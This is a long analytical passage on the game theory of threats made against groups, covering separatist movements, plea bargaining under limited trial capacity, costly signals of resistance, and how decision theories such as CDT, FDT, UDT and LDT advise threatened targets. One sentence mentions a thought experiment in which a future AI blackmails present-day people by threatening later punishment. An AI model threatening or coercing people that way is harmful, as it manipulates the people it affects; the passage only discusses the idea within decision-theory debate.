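Barbara Walter also tested the theory on governments. In her application, the threatener is a government that demands that ethnic minorities stay under its rule and threatens to fight those that won't. A separatist movement is a target that refuses, and the country's other minorities are watching.

In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) examined separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. She graded each government's largest concession to a movement on a four-step scale: nothing, reforms that left territory alone, territorial autonomy, or independence. She counted the country's ethnic groups to measure how many future challengers a government might face. If governments fight to deter others, those with more groups to deter should concede less.

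Walter's main analysis covered 86 movements in 51 countries. As she expected, governments conceded less in countries with more ethnic groups. The coefficient on the number of groups was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.05, in an ordered probit (a standard method for outcomes in ranked categories), which is just significant by the usual test. Governments also conceded less when the land that other groups might claim had more strategic value. Walter found that governments that refused one challenger were significantly less likely to face a second or third. In a later book, *Reputation and Civil War*, she argued that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities what secession would bring upon them.

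The finding about concessions has not held up well. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, compiled a new list of 464 self-determination movements in 120 countries and concluded that earlier lists had missed many peaceful ones. They also disagreed with many of Walter's gradings. She recorded no concession to the Nagas or the Tripuris, for example, though both received their own states within India. Among the 51 movements in both datasets, she found no concession in 59 per cent, while they found none in only 4 per cent.

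Some of this gap arises because Sambanis and colleagues define concessions more broadly than she does. But when they used their own gradings of the shared cases in her analysis and changed nothing else, the coefficient shrank to −0.04. Under a stricter definition, meant to be closer to hers, it was −0.01. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. A further analysis with their full data did not support the theory either.

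A narrower version of the theory may still hold. In *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, Bormann and Savun studied when a concession to one ethnic group was followed by rebellion from another, using data on 120 states between 1946 and 2013. Autonomy granted after fighting raised the risk, but autonomy granted in peacetime did not appear to. The groups that rebelled after seeing others win autonomy by fighting had no autonomy themselves and no share in the central government. Bormann and Savun use India as an example. In the 1950s, its government made concessions only to moderates who rejected violence, and demands for regional autonomy spread without organised armed conflict. After Indira Gandhi began to negotiate with extremists in the late 1960s, violent movements spread across several north-eastern states.

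If this is right, Walter's count of ethnic groups overstates the audience, because most of those groups may be too content, or in too different a situation, to copy one that rebels.

### One bullet

A threatener with a reputation to protect may be willing to punish every refuser. In *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010) consider a threatener who can't punish them all. American prosecutors have far more cases than they can take to trial. Everyone involved knows this, yet most defendants still accept harsh deals.

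They think reputation alone can't explain this. A prosecutor's reputation can convince people that she will do things she would rather not do, but not things they know are beyond her budget. If she can hold only fifty trials a year, being tough in those fifty won't persuade the next defendant that she has money for another.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar compare the defendants to a battalion of unarmed soldiers facing one man with a single bullet, who orders them all to surrender. If they charged together, they would overpower him and lose at most one soldier. He can stop them by announcing that he will shoot whoever charges first. Each soldier wants the charge to happen but wants someone else to lead it, so the whole battalion surrenders without him firing a shot.

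The prosecutor's version of this announcement is a publicly known priority list for her few trials. The defendant at the top knows that a trial is available for him, so he takes the deal. That leaves the trial free for the next defendant, who reasons the same way, and so on down the list. She often doesn't need to publish the list, because everyone understands that more serious charges come first, such as murder before theft.

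### Five defendants and one trial

An example, not taken from Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, shows how much the list matters. Five defendants, Ann, Ben, Carl, Dora and Ed, each face ten years in prison if convicted. The prosecutor can hold only one trial, but whoever is tried is certain to be convicted.

If all five refuse to plead guilty, one goes to prison for ten years and the other four go free, so the five serve an average of two years each.

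Now suppose the prosecutor announces that she will try the first person in alphabetical order who refuses, and offers each defendant nine and a half years. Ann will certainly stand trial if she refuses, whatever the others do, so she saves six months by accepting. Ben can see that Ann will accept and that he will be the one tried if he refuses, so he accepts too. Carl, Dora and Ed accept for the same reason. Together they serve 47.5 years, nearly five times as much as if they had all refused, and the prosecutor holds no trials. By offering slightly less than ten years, she can bring the total as close to fifty as she likes.

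None of them has made a mistake. Ann would be worse off if she refused, even if the other four were sure to refuse too. Ben would gain from a united refusal, but he can't get one without Ann.

The list works only if the prosecutor is willing to hold the one trial. Ed is last, so trying him would not frighten anyone else on the list. If she would rather drop his case than try it, he can refuse safely, and by Selten's argument so can all the others. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar assume that she can credibly threaten any one defendant considered alone. She might be willing to carry out that threat to protect her reputation with next year's defendants, and the list lets her use that one threat against the whole group.

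### When nobody knows the order

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that the order is sometimes unclear. Defendants who don't know their place in it may hold out in the hope that someone else will be tried. The prosecutor can make up for this if she has enough money for more trials, but if she has very little, she needs to make her priorities very clear.

With a clear list, the prosecutor needed only one trial to get the five defendants to accept nine and a half years. Suppose instead that she picks at random among those who refuse. Anyone who refuses alone is certain to be tried, so a defendant who expects the others to accept would still take nine and a half years. But if all five refuse, each has only a one-in-five chance of ten years, and none would accept the offer. Universal acceptance and universal refusal are now both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the defendants expect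 of one another. To be sure of breaking a united refusal, she would have to offer less than two years. If she could hold four trials, each of the five would have an 80 per cent chance of being convicted, and an offer just under eight years would be enough.

*Prosecutorial resources, plea bargaining, and the decision to go to trial* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2001) also finds that the budget matters. In its model, a larger share of guilty defendants accept the prosecutor's plea offer when she has more resources, while all innocent defendants reject it. If the model is realistic, a prosecutor who makes examples of refusers will pick innocent people more often than if she chose defendants at random.

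### Splitting the group with good offers

A threatener can also break up a group by treating some of its members well. A longer version of *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, published in 2009, emphasises that a prosecutor can set defendants' interests against each other by choosing when to make offers and to whom. Small criminal gangs sometimes agree to hold out together, but according to Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, prosecutors usually break such pacts by offering one member a favourable deal or threatening to offer it to his partner. Fear of the gang's revenge doesn't fully prevent this, because a guilty plea is easier to hide than testimony.

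Yeon-Koo Che and Kathryn Spier analysed a similar tactic in civil lawsuits, where one defendant faces several plaintiffs who would share the fixed costs of suing. Suppose there are three plaintiffs, each with a claim worth 100, and a lawsuit costs 150 however many of them join it. Each clears 50 if all three sue and 25 if only two do, while one suing alone would lose 50. The defendant offers the first plaintiff 51, which she accepts because she can't do better whatever the others decide. The second can then clear at most 25, so she accepts 26. The third would lose money by suing alone, so she accepts 1. The defendant pays 78 in total, though the plaintiffs could have cleared 150 by suing together. The others can't count on the first plaintiff to refuse, because she loses nothing by settling.

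### The missing defence lawyer

Simple Justice, a blog by a New York criminal defence lawyer, complained that Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar had left out defence lawyers. Defendants don't face prosecutors alone. A competent lawyer knows how few trials the system can handle and considers this when advising a client. But the post says many lawyers who claim long trial experience have hardly any, and prosecutors know who they are and call their bluff if they push too far.

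The post also disputed that a shortage of courtrooms restrains the prosecutor deciding whether to go to trial. Its author had often tested the theory by refusing to settle, and had never seen a prosecutor back out of a trial. The offer might improve considerably at the last minute, but if the client still refused, the case went to trial. Many people become prosecutors to get trial experience. The shortage doesn't much affect an individual prosecutor, who needs only one courtroom to try a case and faces little more than some teasing at the bar after a loss.

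*c* may be large for the prosecutor's office but close to zero, or even negative, for the individual prosecutor. If so, refusing is more dangerous than the office's budget would suggest, and Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's account is stronger, because their list depends on the prosecutor's willingness to hold the one trial. The lawyer's remark about inexperienced colleagues suggests that the real order of priority depends on who represents the defendant as well as on the charge.

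One public defender, however, replied under the post that prosecutors had backed down on several occasions, mostly in minor assault cases, and that it helped to have eight cases awaiting trial at once as the legal time limit ran down. This fits a priority list, since minor assaults are near the bottom and the prosecutor may run out of trials before reaching them. Another reader compared a plea bargain to fire insurance, in which people accept a small but certain loss to avoid a possible large one. He added that the comparison is imperfect because fires strike at random, while a prosecutor is more like an arsonist who deliberately burns uninsured houses.

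### Where a resister stands on the list

In the example of the five defendants, all of them comply if it is in their interest. Suppose instead that Ann, who is first on the prosecutor's list, is a resister and refuses any offer. She stands trial and gets ten years. The prosecutor now has no trials left, so the other four can safely refuse and go free, which spares them a combined 38 years in prison.

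A prosecutor who knew that Ann would refuse to settle would put her at the bottom of the list. The other four would then settle for nine and a half years each, leaving the unused trial for her. She gets ten years in either case, but when she is at the bottom, her refusal doesn't help any of the others.

The group of 1,000 compliers and 10 resisters illustrates the same point. Suppose the threatener can carry out only one punishment. If the resisters are scattered at random through his list, he collects from about 91 compliers on average before he reaches the first resister and uses up his punishment. If he knows who the resisters are and puts them last, he collects from all 1,000 compliers. A public reputation for refusing helps him here, because he can use it to order the list.

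It may also help the resisters. After the compliers, he has one punishment left for ten people. If he chooses among them at random, each has a one in ten chance of losing 100, an average loss of 10, which is what a complier loses. With twenty resisters, the average loss would be 5. In general, if he can carry out *T* punishments, resisters lose less on average than compliers once there are more than *T* × *h*/*d* resisters. That takes 11 people in this example, whereas 203 had to refuse to make the threat unprofitable when the threatener could punish everyone. The compliers can't benefit by joining the resisters, because anyone who refuses from higher up the list gets the punishment herself.

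The resisters' advantage lasts only as long as punishments are scarce. If the threatener can carry out ten punishments, all ten resisters lose 100. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar expect that trials would likewise become less scarce if plea bargaining disappeared. They think legislatures would probably pay for more trials or make them cheaper before letting suspects go uncharged, so they don't claim that defendants as a group would gain from abolishing plea bargaining.

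## Can resisters avoid punishment by showing what they are?

Punishing a resister leaves the threatener worse off and gets no money out of her, so one might expect him to leave her alone once he knows she is a resister. A reader of *Blackmail, continued* suggested that an agent who makes her resistance clear will cause the blackmailer to pick an easier target. Another reader replied that the blackmailer would threaten her anyway unless he had a definite way to tell resisters from everyone else, because otherwise other people would pretend to be resisters.

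### Who has to be convinced

A resister can avoid punishment by showing what she is only if three things are true. She must be able to prove that she is a resister. The threatener must respond by exempting her, rather than moving her to the bottom of his priority list and keeping a punishment in reserve for her. And, as a reader of Armstrong's post pointed out, the compliers must understand that he exempted her because she is a different kind of agent, so that they don't expect the same treatment if they refuse.

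Compliers will keep paying only if they understand well enough why some refusers go unpunished, and how well depends on what they stand to lose. If paying costs 10 and punishment costs 100, a complier keeps paying as long as she thinks the chance of punishment is above one in ten. Suppose she starts out 95 per cent sure that the threatener is strict, meaning that he punishes ordinary people who refuse, and thinks that otherwise he has stopped punishing anyone. If she believes a strict threatener would recognise and exempt only one refuser in five, her confidence that he is strict falls to 79 per cent after he lets one refuser go, 43 per cent after the second, 13 per cent after the third and 3 per cent after the fourth, when she stops paying. If she believes he would exempt four in five, she is still 67 per cent sure after ten releases and keeps paying.

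The threatener can therefore safely exempt ten resisters only if the compliers have a good idea of who those resisters are. Announcing that the ten were special cases wouldn't convince the compliers, since a threatener who had run out of money for punishments would announce the same thing.

### A signal that anyone can send

Suppose the threatener exempts everyone who sends a certain signal, such as a public pledge that takes time and money to make. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature.

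Suppose it costs *f* to send a signal that one is a resister, and *d* to pay the threatener. A complier will copy the signal if *f* is less than *d*, because she loses less that way than by paying. The signal therefore distinguishes resisters only if *f* is at least *d*, and then a resister who sends it does no better than someone who pays. If the payment is 10, for example, all the compliers will copy a signal that costs 4, and a signal that costs 10 leaves the resister as badly off as they are. She would still rather lose 10 than suffer a punishment of 100, and she may prefer wasting the money to giving it to the threatener.

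A signal that anyone can easily send wouldn't protect resisters for long. If everyone sends it and the threatener honours it, he gains nothing from his threats, so he will either ignore the signal or start checking whether the senders really are resisters.

Suppose he checks by picking a share *t* of those who signal, threatening them in earnest and punishing any who refuse. A copier gives in when he tests her, so copying costs her *f* + *td* on average. This deters her if

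*f* + *td* ≥ *d*.

A real resister refuses when he tests her and suffers *h*, so she expects to lose *f* + *th*. Because *h* is larger than *d*, this is more than *f* + *td*, and so it is again at least *d*. With *d* at 10 and *h* at 100, the figures are:

| Share of signallers tested (*t*) | Lowest signal cost that deters copying (*f*) | Real resister's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
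| 10% | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 5 | 55 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 |

Testing can reduce what real resisters lose by signalling, but they lose far more from the tests than they save on the signal. The threatener could punish only some of those who refuse when tested. Copiers will still give in as long as the chance of punishment is above *d*/*h*, or one in ten. At that rate, a real resister's average loss falls to 10, the same as a complier's. It can't go any lower, because a complier can do everything a resister does, including refusing when tested, and would do so if she lost less on average that way than by giving in.

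A signal therefore helps only if it costs real resisters less than it costs compliers. Suppose the threatener demands 10 and punishment costs a resister 100. If the signal costs a resister 2 and a complier at least 10, compliers won't copy it, and the resister saves 8 compared with paying. If the threatener tests 5 per cent of signallers and punishes those who refuse, she loses 7 on average, which is still less than the demand. If he tests more than 8 per cent, she would lose less by paying.

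### Records and empty pockets

Building a record of past refusals hurts a real resister as much as it would hurt anyone else, even though she would have refused anyway, and a complier can build the same record if the result is worth it. Suppose a target loses 100 from each punishment and 10 from each payment. The threatener exempts anyone he has already punished five times, and each target can expect another fifty threats after that. A target would lose 500 by building the record and 550 by paying every time, so compliers will build it too. If the threatener requires six punishments, a target would lose 600 by building the record and 560 by paying. Compliers will then stop copying the resister, but she will also lose more than she would have by paying.

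A resister suffers less in building a record of refusals that nobody punished, but that record is weaker evidence that they would refuse under real pressure. The Finnish hospital doctor who never gave in to patients' relatives had met no serious retaliation, so a doctor who would give in under real pressure could have the same record. A resister can also appear to give in. The Finnish doctor described a couple of cases in which relatives demanded something that was medically right anyway. The doctor did it for that reason, but worried about the signal it sent.

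Being unable to pay is harder to copy. A racketeer gets nothing from a shopkeeper with no money, and he can exempt her without encouraging the others to refuse, because they know that they can pay. They could imitate her only by putting their own money out of reach, which would probably cost them more than the racketeer demands. He does have to check, because if he took shopkeepers at their word, many would falsely claim to have no money. A law that forbids payment is an attempt to make a whole group unable to pay.

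A target may also make herself unable to respond to threats. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, discusses an example he names after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he unlocks his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, knows what it does, and realises that threats are now pointless. Parfit supposes that the man couldn't fake this, perhaps because the drug gives people a characteristic look in the eyes. But while he is drugged, the man beats his children and burns his manuscripts.

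Parfit's robber threatens only one household. If he were robbing a whole street, every household would want the drug unless its effects were worse than losing the contents of the safe. Anyone who took the drug really would be immune, so this wouldn't be mimicry in the earlier sense. The robber would gain nothing by testing them, and if enough households took the drug, he would make a loss.

### Translucent people

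A threatener who could read a target's character directly might not need a signal. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interest gives people reason to keep their agreements, and how well people can read one another matters a great deal to his argument. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) sets out the argument, which compares straightforward maximisers, who break an agreement whenever doing so benefits them, with constrained maximisers, who keep agreements with people they expect to do the same.

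Suppose an agreement that both sides keep is worth 3 to each, and having no agreement is worth 1. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, nobody makes agreements with a straightforward maximiser, who always gets 1. A constrained maximiser gets 3 when she meets someone of her own kind and 1 otherwise. She averages 1.2 if one person in ten is like her, and 2.8 if nine in ten are. Her disposition benefits her more when it is more common, but only if other people recognise it.

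Nobody is fully transparent, so Gauthier also argued from the weaker assumption that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often tell how they are disposed to act but sometimes get it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

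The rarer a disposition is, the better people must be at recognising it. To extend the example, suppose someone who exploits a trusting partner gets 4 and the partner gets 0. Let *p* be the share of constrained maximisers. They do better than straightforward maximisers only if the chance that two of them recognise each other is more than 1 + 1/(2*p*) times the chance that one of them wrongly trusts a straightforward maximiser. Correct recognition must be more than twice as likely as misplaced trust if constrained maximisers are half the population, and more than 51 times as likely if they are one in a hundred.

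Constrained maximisers benefit from dealing with one another, whereas resisters don't deal with one another at all and benefit from greater numbers only because these make the threat harder to carry out.

Resisters are easier to identify than constrained maximisers, though. Mintoff points out that if two constrained maximisers will each cooperate only if they expect the other to, they can know everything about each other's dispositions and still both be left waiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem, in which computer programs that can read each other before choosing may loop forever without making a choice. A resister refuses whatever the threatener does, so if he can read her disposition at all, he already knows what she will do.

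Translucency can also make mimicry harder. Capraro and Halpern (2016) use it to explain why people cooperate: someone who decides to cheat may believe that her partner will sense her guilt. A complier posing as a resister might give herself away too. Suppose the threatener sees through a copier with probability *s* and makes her pay, but also misreads a real resister with probability *e* and punishes her. A signal that costs (1 − *s*)*d* is then enough to deter copying, and the resister's average loss is

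(1 − *s*)*d* + *eh*.

A resister's average loss is less than *d*, the loss from complying, if *e* is less than *s* × *d*/*h*. In the running example, the threatener must be more than ten times as likely to detect a fake as to mistake a real resister for one. If he detects 60 per cent of fakes and misjudges 5 per cent of resisters, sending the signal need only mean a loss of 4, and a resister loses 9 on average, slightly less than a complier. If he misjudges 7 per cent, she loses 11, which is more than a complier loses.

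Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, suggests that Gauthier's argument may hold only for one person who enters a population of simple rule-followers, and not when the others also choose rationally. The same doubt applies to resisters. One newcomer can safely rely on a threatener's habit of skipping known resisters. But if many compliers notice the habit and genuinely become resisters, the threatener loses a payment each time and has good reason to stop skipping them.

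### What Gauthier says about resisting threats

The closest thing to a resister in Gauthier's theory of agreements is someone he calls narrowly compliant. Koons (1994) explains in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* that such a person joins a cooperative scheme only if it gives her at least a fair share, while a broadly compliant person is trustworthy but doesn't insist on fair terms.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, discusses threats mostly from the threatener's side. In his example, one farmer tells another that he will let their shared lane fall into ruin if she stops helping to maintain it. If she stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves him worse off than maintaining the lane alone, as he would have done if he had never made the threat. Gauthier concludes that carrying it out would be irrational. A rational person who knows this about himself can't sincerely make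 the threat.

Gauthier treats a policy of making and enforcing threats differently. His example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating once may lose the firm money, but it is still rational if the firm is better off than it would have been without the policy. He excludes only "apocalyptic" threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy gains.

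This distinction works against a resister in a large group. On Gauthier's account, a threatener who deals with her alone has no reason to punish her. But a policy of threatening a thousand compliers and ten resisters leaves him well ahead even after he punishes all ten, so he has a reason to punish them. If she were the only resister, the limit on apocalyptic threats would protect her only if punishing her cost him more than the 10,000 he collects from the compliers.

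Gauthier says much less about targets. He remarks that a policy of making threats may be rational only where some people are irrational, since the rational response to a would-be threatener may be "a policy of threat resistance". He doesn't pursue this idea or ask what happens to a few rational resisters among many people who give in.

Parfit pressed Gauthier on what a resister should do if a threat arrives anyway. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other perfectly. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the first man then threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later held that people should act on a disposition only while they have reason to believe that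 acquiring it made their lives go better.

Parfit replied that this is still too strict. If ignoring threats had saved the man's life in the past, he would now have to die rather than give up a coconut, even with a rescue party already on the beach. Parfit thinks it can be rational to become disposed to ignore threats even when it is irrational to act on that disposition.

When a threat is made against a group, the threatener might threaten a known resister deliberately, not just by mistake, because he may want to punish her in front of the others. Under Gauthier's revised rule, she should keep refusing only if her reputation has already spared her more harm than the punishment would cause. If she would lose 10 each time she complied and 100 if punished, her reputation must already have prevented at least ten threats. A defendant facing a prosecutor for the first time has not yet had any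 threats prevented this way, so under that rule she should settle.

### Threateners who punish by rule

Some threateners ignore what kind of person they are threatening. If a prosecutor works like a script, as one of Armstrong's readers guessed, a resister who signals to him is worse off than one who keeps quiet, because she gives something up to send the signal and is punished anyway.

A threatener may also deliberately adopt a rule of punishing every refuser. If he can't predict how many compliers would copy the resisters he exempts, the rule is an easy way to guard against imitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that agents whom others can read may do better by binding themselves to a fixed procedure than by following whatever intentions they form at the time. This would apply to a threatener whose targets watch him for signs of leniency.

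If the threatener punishes every resister because the rule benefits him, he should drop it when it no longer does. Suppose a quarter of the compliers would copy the resisters if he made exceptions. In a group of 1,010, exceptions become worthwhile once there are 60 resisters, because punishing them would cost him 2,400 and the copying would cost him about 2,375. Sixty is far fewer than the 203 refusals needed to make the threat itself unprofitable. With only ten resisters, the punishments would cost him 400 and the copying 2,500, so he would keep the rule.

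A threatener who follows his rule out of habit won't make even this adjustment. He may look the same from outside as one who would, but a target can check whether he has ever let off someone who plainly couldn't pay. If he punishes even those people, she probably won't gain anything by proving that she won't pay. Even under FDT, she then has no reason to refuse unless her policy, or one she shares with others, can affect what he does.

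## What do rival decision theories tell a member of a threatened group to do?

A target who follows causal decision theory (CDT) pays once a credible threat has reached her, unless refusing would bring large enough benefits later. Refusing would be worth the extra 90 she loses through the punishment if it prevented more than nine future demands of 10 each. That could be true for a shopkeeper who expects the same racketeer every month, but not for a defendant who will never face charges again.

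Pruss (2015) points out that a policy of never paying blackmailers doesn't protect a follower of CDT if she can drop it once somebody has blackmailed her. He has experimented with a model in which making a commitment changes the agent's utility function, the measure of how much she values each outcome, and so gives her a new reason to keep her word.

Against a single blackmailer, she would still commit in advance to refusing if she could. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats theories like functional decision theory (FDT) as a "generalized precommitment", in which the agent always does whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier.

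When a threat targets a group, the theories can disagree even about what to do beforehand. Suppose a follower of CDT is one of 1,010 targets, about a tenth of whom refuse, and someone offers her a device that would bind her to refuse. Her refusal has practically no chance of stopping the threat, so the device would turn a loss of 10 into a loss of 100. Under CDT, she should turn it down unless her example would cause many others to refuse. A follower of FDT or updateless decision theory (UDT) would also count the people who refuse because they reason as she does, even if she has no causal influence on them.

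### How likely must the policy be to stop the threat?

The calculation below is an illustration, though the blackmailer with an error rate in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper is a special case of it. Let π be the probability that a target's policy is pivotal, meaning that the threatener threatens her if her policy is to comply but not if it is to refuse. Assume that he is certain to threaten her if her policy is to comply.

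A complier loses *d*. A resister loses nothing if her policy is pivotal and *h* if it isn't, so she loses (1 − π)*h* on average. Refusing is better when (1 − π)*h* is less than *d*, or

π > 1 − *d*/*h*.

With *d* at 10 and *h* at 100, π must be above 90 per cent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the target loses $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, so π must be above 99.9 per cent. This matches their result that the agent pays once the blackmailer's error rate passes 0.1 per cent.

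A resister in a threatened group needs her policy to succeed nine times in ten, because she saves only 10 when it works and loses an extra 90 when it fails. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case in which the odds favour joining in. Ten people can each spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. Followers of CDT stay at home unless they already expect the other nine to vote. Followers of FDT vote, because each recognises that the others reason the same way. A voter needs only a one in a thousand chance that the other nine will vote.

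A heavier punishment raises the threshold. If *h* goes from 10 times the demand to 100 times, π must be above 99 per cent. The threatener can make refusal harder to justify by increasing *h*, even though *h* has no effect on *r\**, the share of refusals that makes the threat unprofitable. The threshold falls if he can't punish everyone who refuses. Suppose *h* is 10 times the demand and he can punish only half of them. A resister whose policy fails then loses 50 on average, and π need only be above 80 per cent. If he can punish only one in ten, she loses no more than a complier does, so she can refuse even if her policy has no influence on him.

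In some cases, enough other people refuse that the threatener might drop the threat even if she were a complier. Those cases don't affect her choice, so π is her chance of being pivotal in the remaining cases, where he would threaten a complier.

### How many others share the policy?

A lone resister can be pivotal in her own case if the threatener recognises and exempts her. If he treats everyone alike, π depends mostly on how many other targets share her policy. In the earlier group of 1,010, the threat loses money once 203 people refuse. Suppose some of the targets are UDT agents who reason alike, each of the others refuses independently with a probability of one in ten, and the threatener foresees how many will refuse.

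| UDT agents who reason alike | Chance that their refusal stops the threat | Average loss from refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Practically 0 | 100 | Pay |
| 100 | 10% | 90 | Pay |
| 113 | 50% | 50 | Pay |
| 126 | 91% | 9 | Refuse |
| 140 | Over 99% | Under 1 | Refuse |

A reader of *Blackmail, continued* thought that the presence of CDT agents would "to some degree" weaken a UDT agent's incentive to refuse. In this example the change is more abrupt, because 100 UDT agents should pay but 126 should all refuse.

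UDT agents would need greater numbers if they knew less about how often the other targets refuse. Suppose they think it equally likely that the other targets refuse at a rate of 5 per cent or 15 per cent. The average is still 10 per cent, but it now takes 166 UDT agents to bring π above 90 per cent. With 126, they would stop the threat if the true rate were 15 per cent but would almost certainly fail if it were 5 per cent.

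It is also unclear who counts as sharing the policy. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that two agents can share an ideal decision theory without sharing a decision procedure. They may model the problem differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts when the exact calculation is too hard. Suppose 140 people in the group consider themselves UDT agents, but 40 of them are pessimistic about the rest and decide to pay. The other 100 then have only about a 4 per cent chance of stopping the threat by refusing, so they should pay too, as the pessimists expected.

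FDT doesn't yet have a method for settling how strongly people's decisions are linked. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares tell an agent to imagine a mathematical function giving a different output from its real one, but don't explain how to work out what else would change. They acknowledge that this is an open problem. An FDT agent in a threatened group needs a solution, because when she imagines her own procedure recommending refusal, she must decide whether to imagine 10 refusals or 140.

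Ordinary people are even less uniform. Rob Bensinger discussed a thought experiment in which a future AI blackmails people in the present by threatening to punish them later. He remarked that people don't follow any decision theory consistently, and that some would presumably give in and others resist, as happens with ordinary blackmail.

### Threats that exist because somebody will pay

Armstrong's conclusion that even a perfect UDT agent must sometimes give in therefore holds for ten UDT agents among 1,000 compliers. Their policy does not affect whether the prosecutor makes the threat. Judged before any threat arrives, each of them loses 10 under a policy of paying and 100 under a policy of refusing.

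Mikhail Samin takes a different view in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* and the discussion below it, which concern logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories that includes FDT and UDT. One reader asked what an LDT agent should do if a boulder rolled towards her car. She would obviously swerve, and the reader worried that this gave other agents a reason to make themselves look like boulders, or to stop modelling LDT agents in any detail. If nobody has predicted her behaviour, she seems to have no reason to refuse to give in.

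Samin replied that LDT agents swerve for natural boulders but not for boulders that someone created to influence people's choices. On this view, LDT agents ignore a threatener who commits himself to a threat because he expects some possible agents to give in, even if he never thought about LDT agents in particular. They should therefore refuse the offers of a prosecutor who threatens everybody because most defendants settle, even if there are only ten LDT agents.

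Samin accepts that LDT agents pay their rent, because a landlord who would evict nonpaying tenants anyway, to replace them with someone who pays, is only giving a warning. The same is true of a prosecutor who would seek the long sentence anyway, for the conviction or the trial experience. Samin's rule applies only if the prosecutor seeks the long sentence to pressure defendants.

Another reader raised Armstrong's problem, writing that even a smart person shouldn't ignore the state's threats of punishment, because the state has an interest in carrying them out *pour encourager les autres* (to encourage the others). Samin answered that if society consisted mostly of smart individuals, they would overthrow a government that did something unfair rather than give in to it. That may be true, but it doesn't help the minority of UDT agents in Armstrong's argument. Armstrong accepts that refusal works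 when most people refuse.

Samin gives two tests for when to refuse, and they conflict when the threat is against a group. In his first reply about the boulder, he says that UDT and FDT agents swerve to the extent that giving in has no bearing on whether people throw boulders at them. Under this test of influence, the ten UDT agents should pay. His remark about boulders that someone created in the hope that people would swerve gives a test of origin, under which they should refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares use a test of influence. Their agent pays a blackmailer with a high enough error rate, even though the blackmailer is plainly making a threat in the hope of payment.

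To defend the test of origin, Samin would have to show that a policy of ignoring all such threats does better overall than giving in when refusal is futile. He says he would be moderately surprised if UDT or FDT yielded a better policy than his, but he doesn't derive his policy from either theory. When a reader asked whether anyone could formalise LDT well enough to prove such results, another reader recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party about a year earlier that this was an open problem.

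His view is more plausible if the relevant population is very large. Samin explains that the post is mostly about AI systems and agents "in a larger universe". If threateners across many situations decide what to do based on how agents in general respond, and enough of those agents are LDT agents, a shared policy of ignoring threats could determine whether threateners make them, even though it doesn't help ten particular defendants. A selfish defendant would still have reason to follow the policy only if she expected it to spare her more harm elsewhere than she suffers in court. A US prosecutor is unlikely to base his offers on how agents in general behave when he can look at defendants in his own district.

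### Refusing some of the time

Samin's main proposal is for situations where refusing every time would be too harmful. The target chooses a probability of giving in that is just low enough that the threatener gains nothing by making the threat. Samin takes the idea from a piece of fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, where it solves the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

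Suppose an equal split of $10 is fair and the proposer offers $4, keeping $6. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the other player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to offer an equal split. A reader suggested a simpler rule, under which the probability of accepting equals the share offered. This also makes the equal split the best offer, but it wastes more money because players refuse low offers more often. They accept $4 only 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 83 per cent under Yudkowsky's rule. For an offer of $1, the figures are 10 and 55 per cent.

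Samin applies the same method to Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. Samin treats a payoff of 2 each as fair, since the players could average that by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If one driver commits to going straight and the other swerves with probability *p*, the first driver's average payoff is

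5*p* − 100(1 − *p*).

This is below 2 as long as *p* is below about 97.1 per cent. The second driver can therefore swerve 97 per cent of the time and still leave the first with only 1.85, less than he would have got from the coin toss. She loses about 4 on average, compared with 100 if she never swerved.

If one person is blackmailed, with *d* at 10 and the threatener's punishment cost *c* at 40, the threat is unprofitable if she gives in less than 80 per cent of the time. Refusing slightly more than 20 per cent of the time therefore deters him as well as always refusing. If he threatens her anyway, she loses 28 on average, rather than the 100 she would lose by always refusing.

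Samin doesn't work out the rule for groups, but the calculation is short. The threatener responds to the overall share of refusals, which must reach *r\**, or 20 per cent. If a share *s* of the targets follow the rule and everyone else complies, each follower must refuse with probability at least 0.2/*s*. The last column of the table applies the earlier threshold for π with the smaller loss in place of *h*.

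| Share of targets who follow the rule | How often each must refuse | Average loss if the threat comes anyway | π needed to justify the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 28 | 64% |
| 50% | 40% | 46 | 78% |
| 25% | 80% | 82 | 88% |
| 20% | 100% | 100 | 90% |
| 1% | No probability is enough | – | – |

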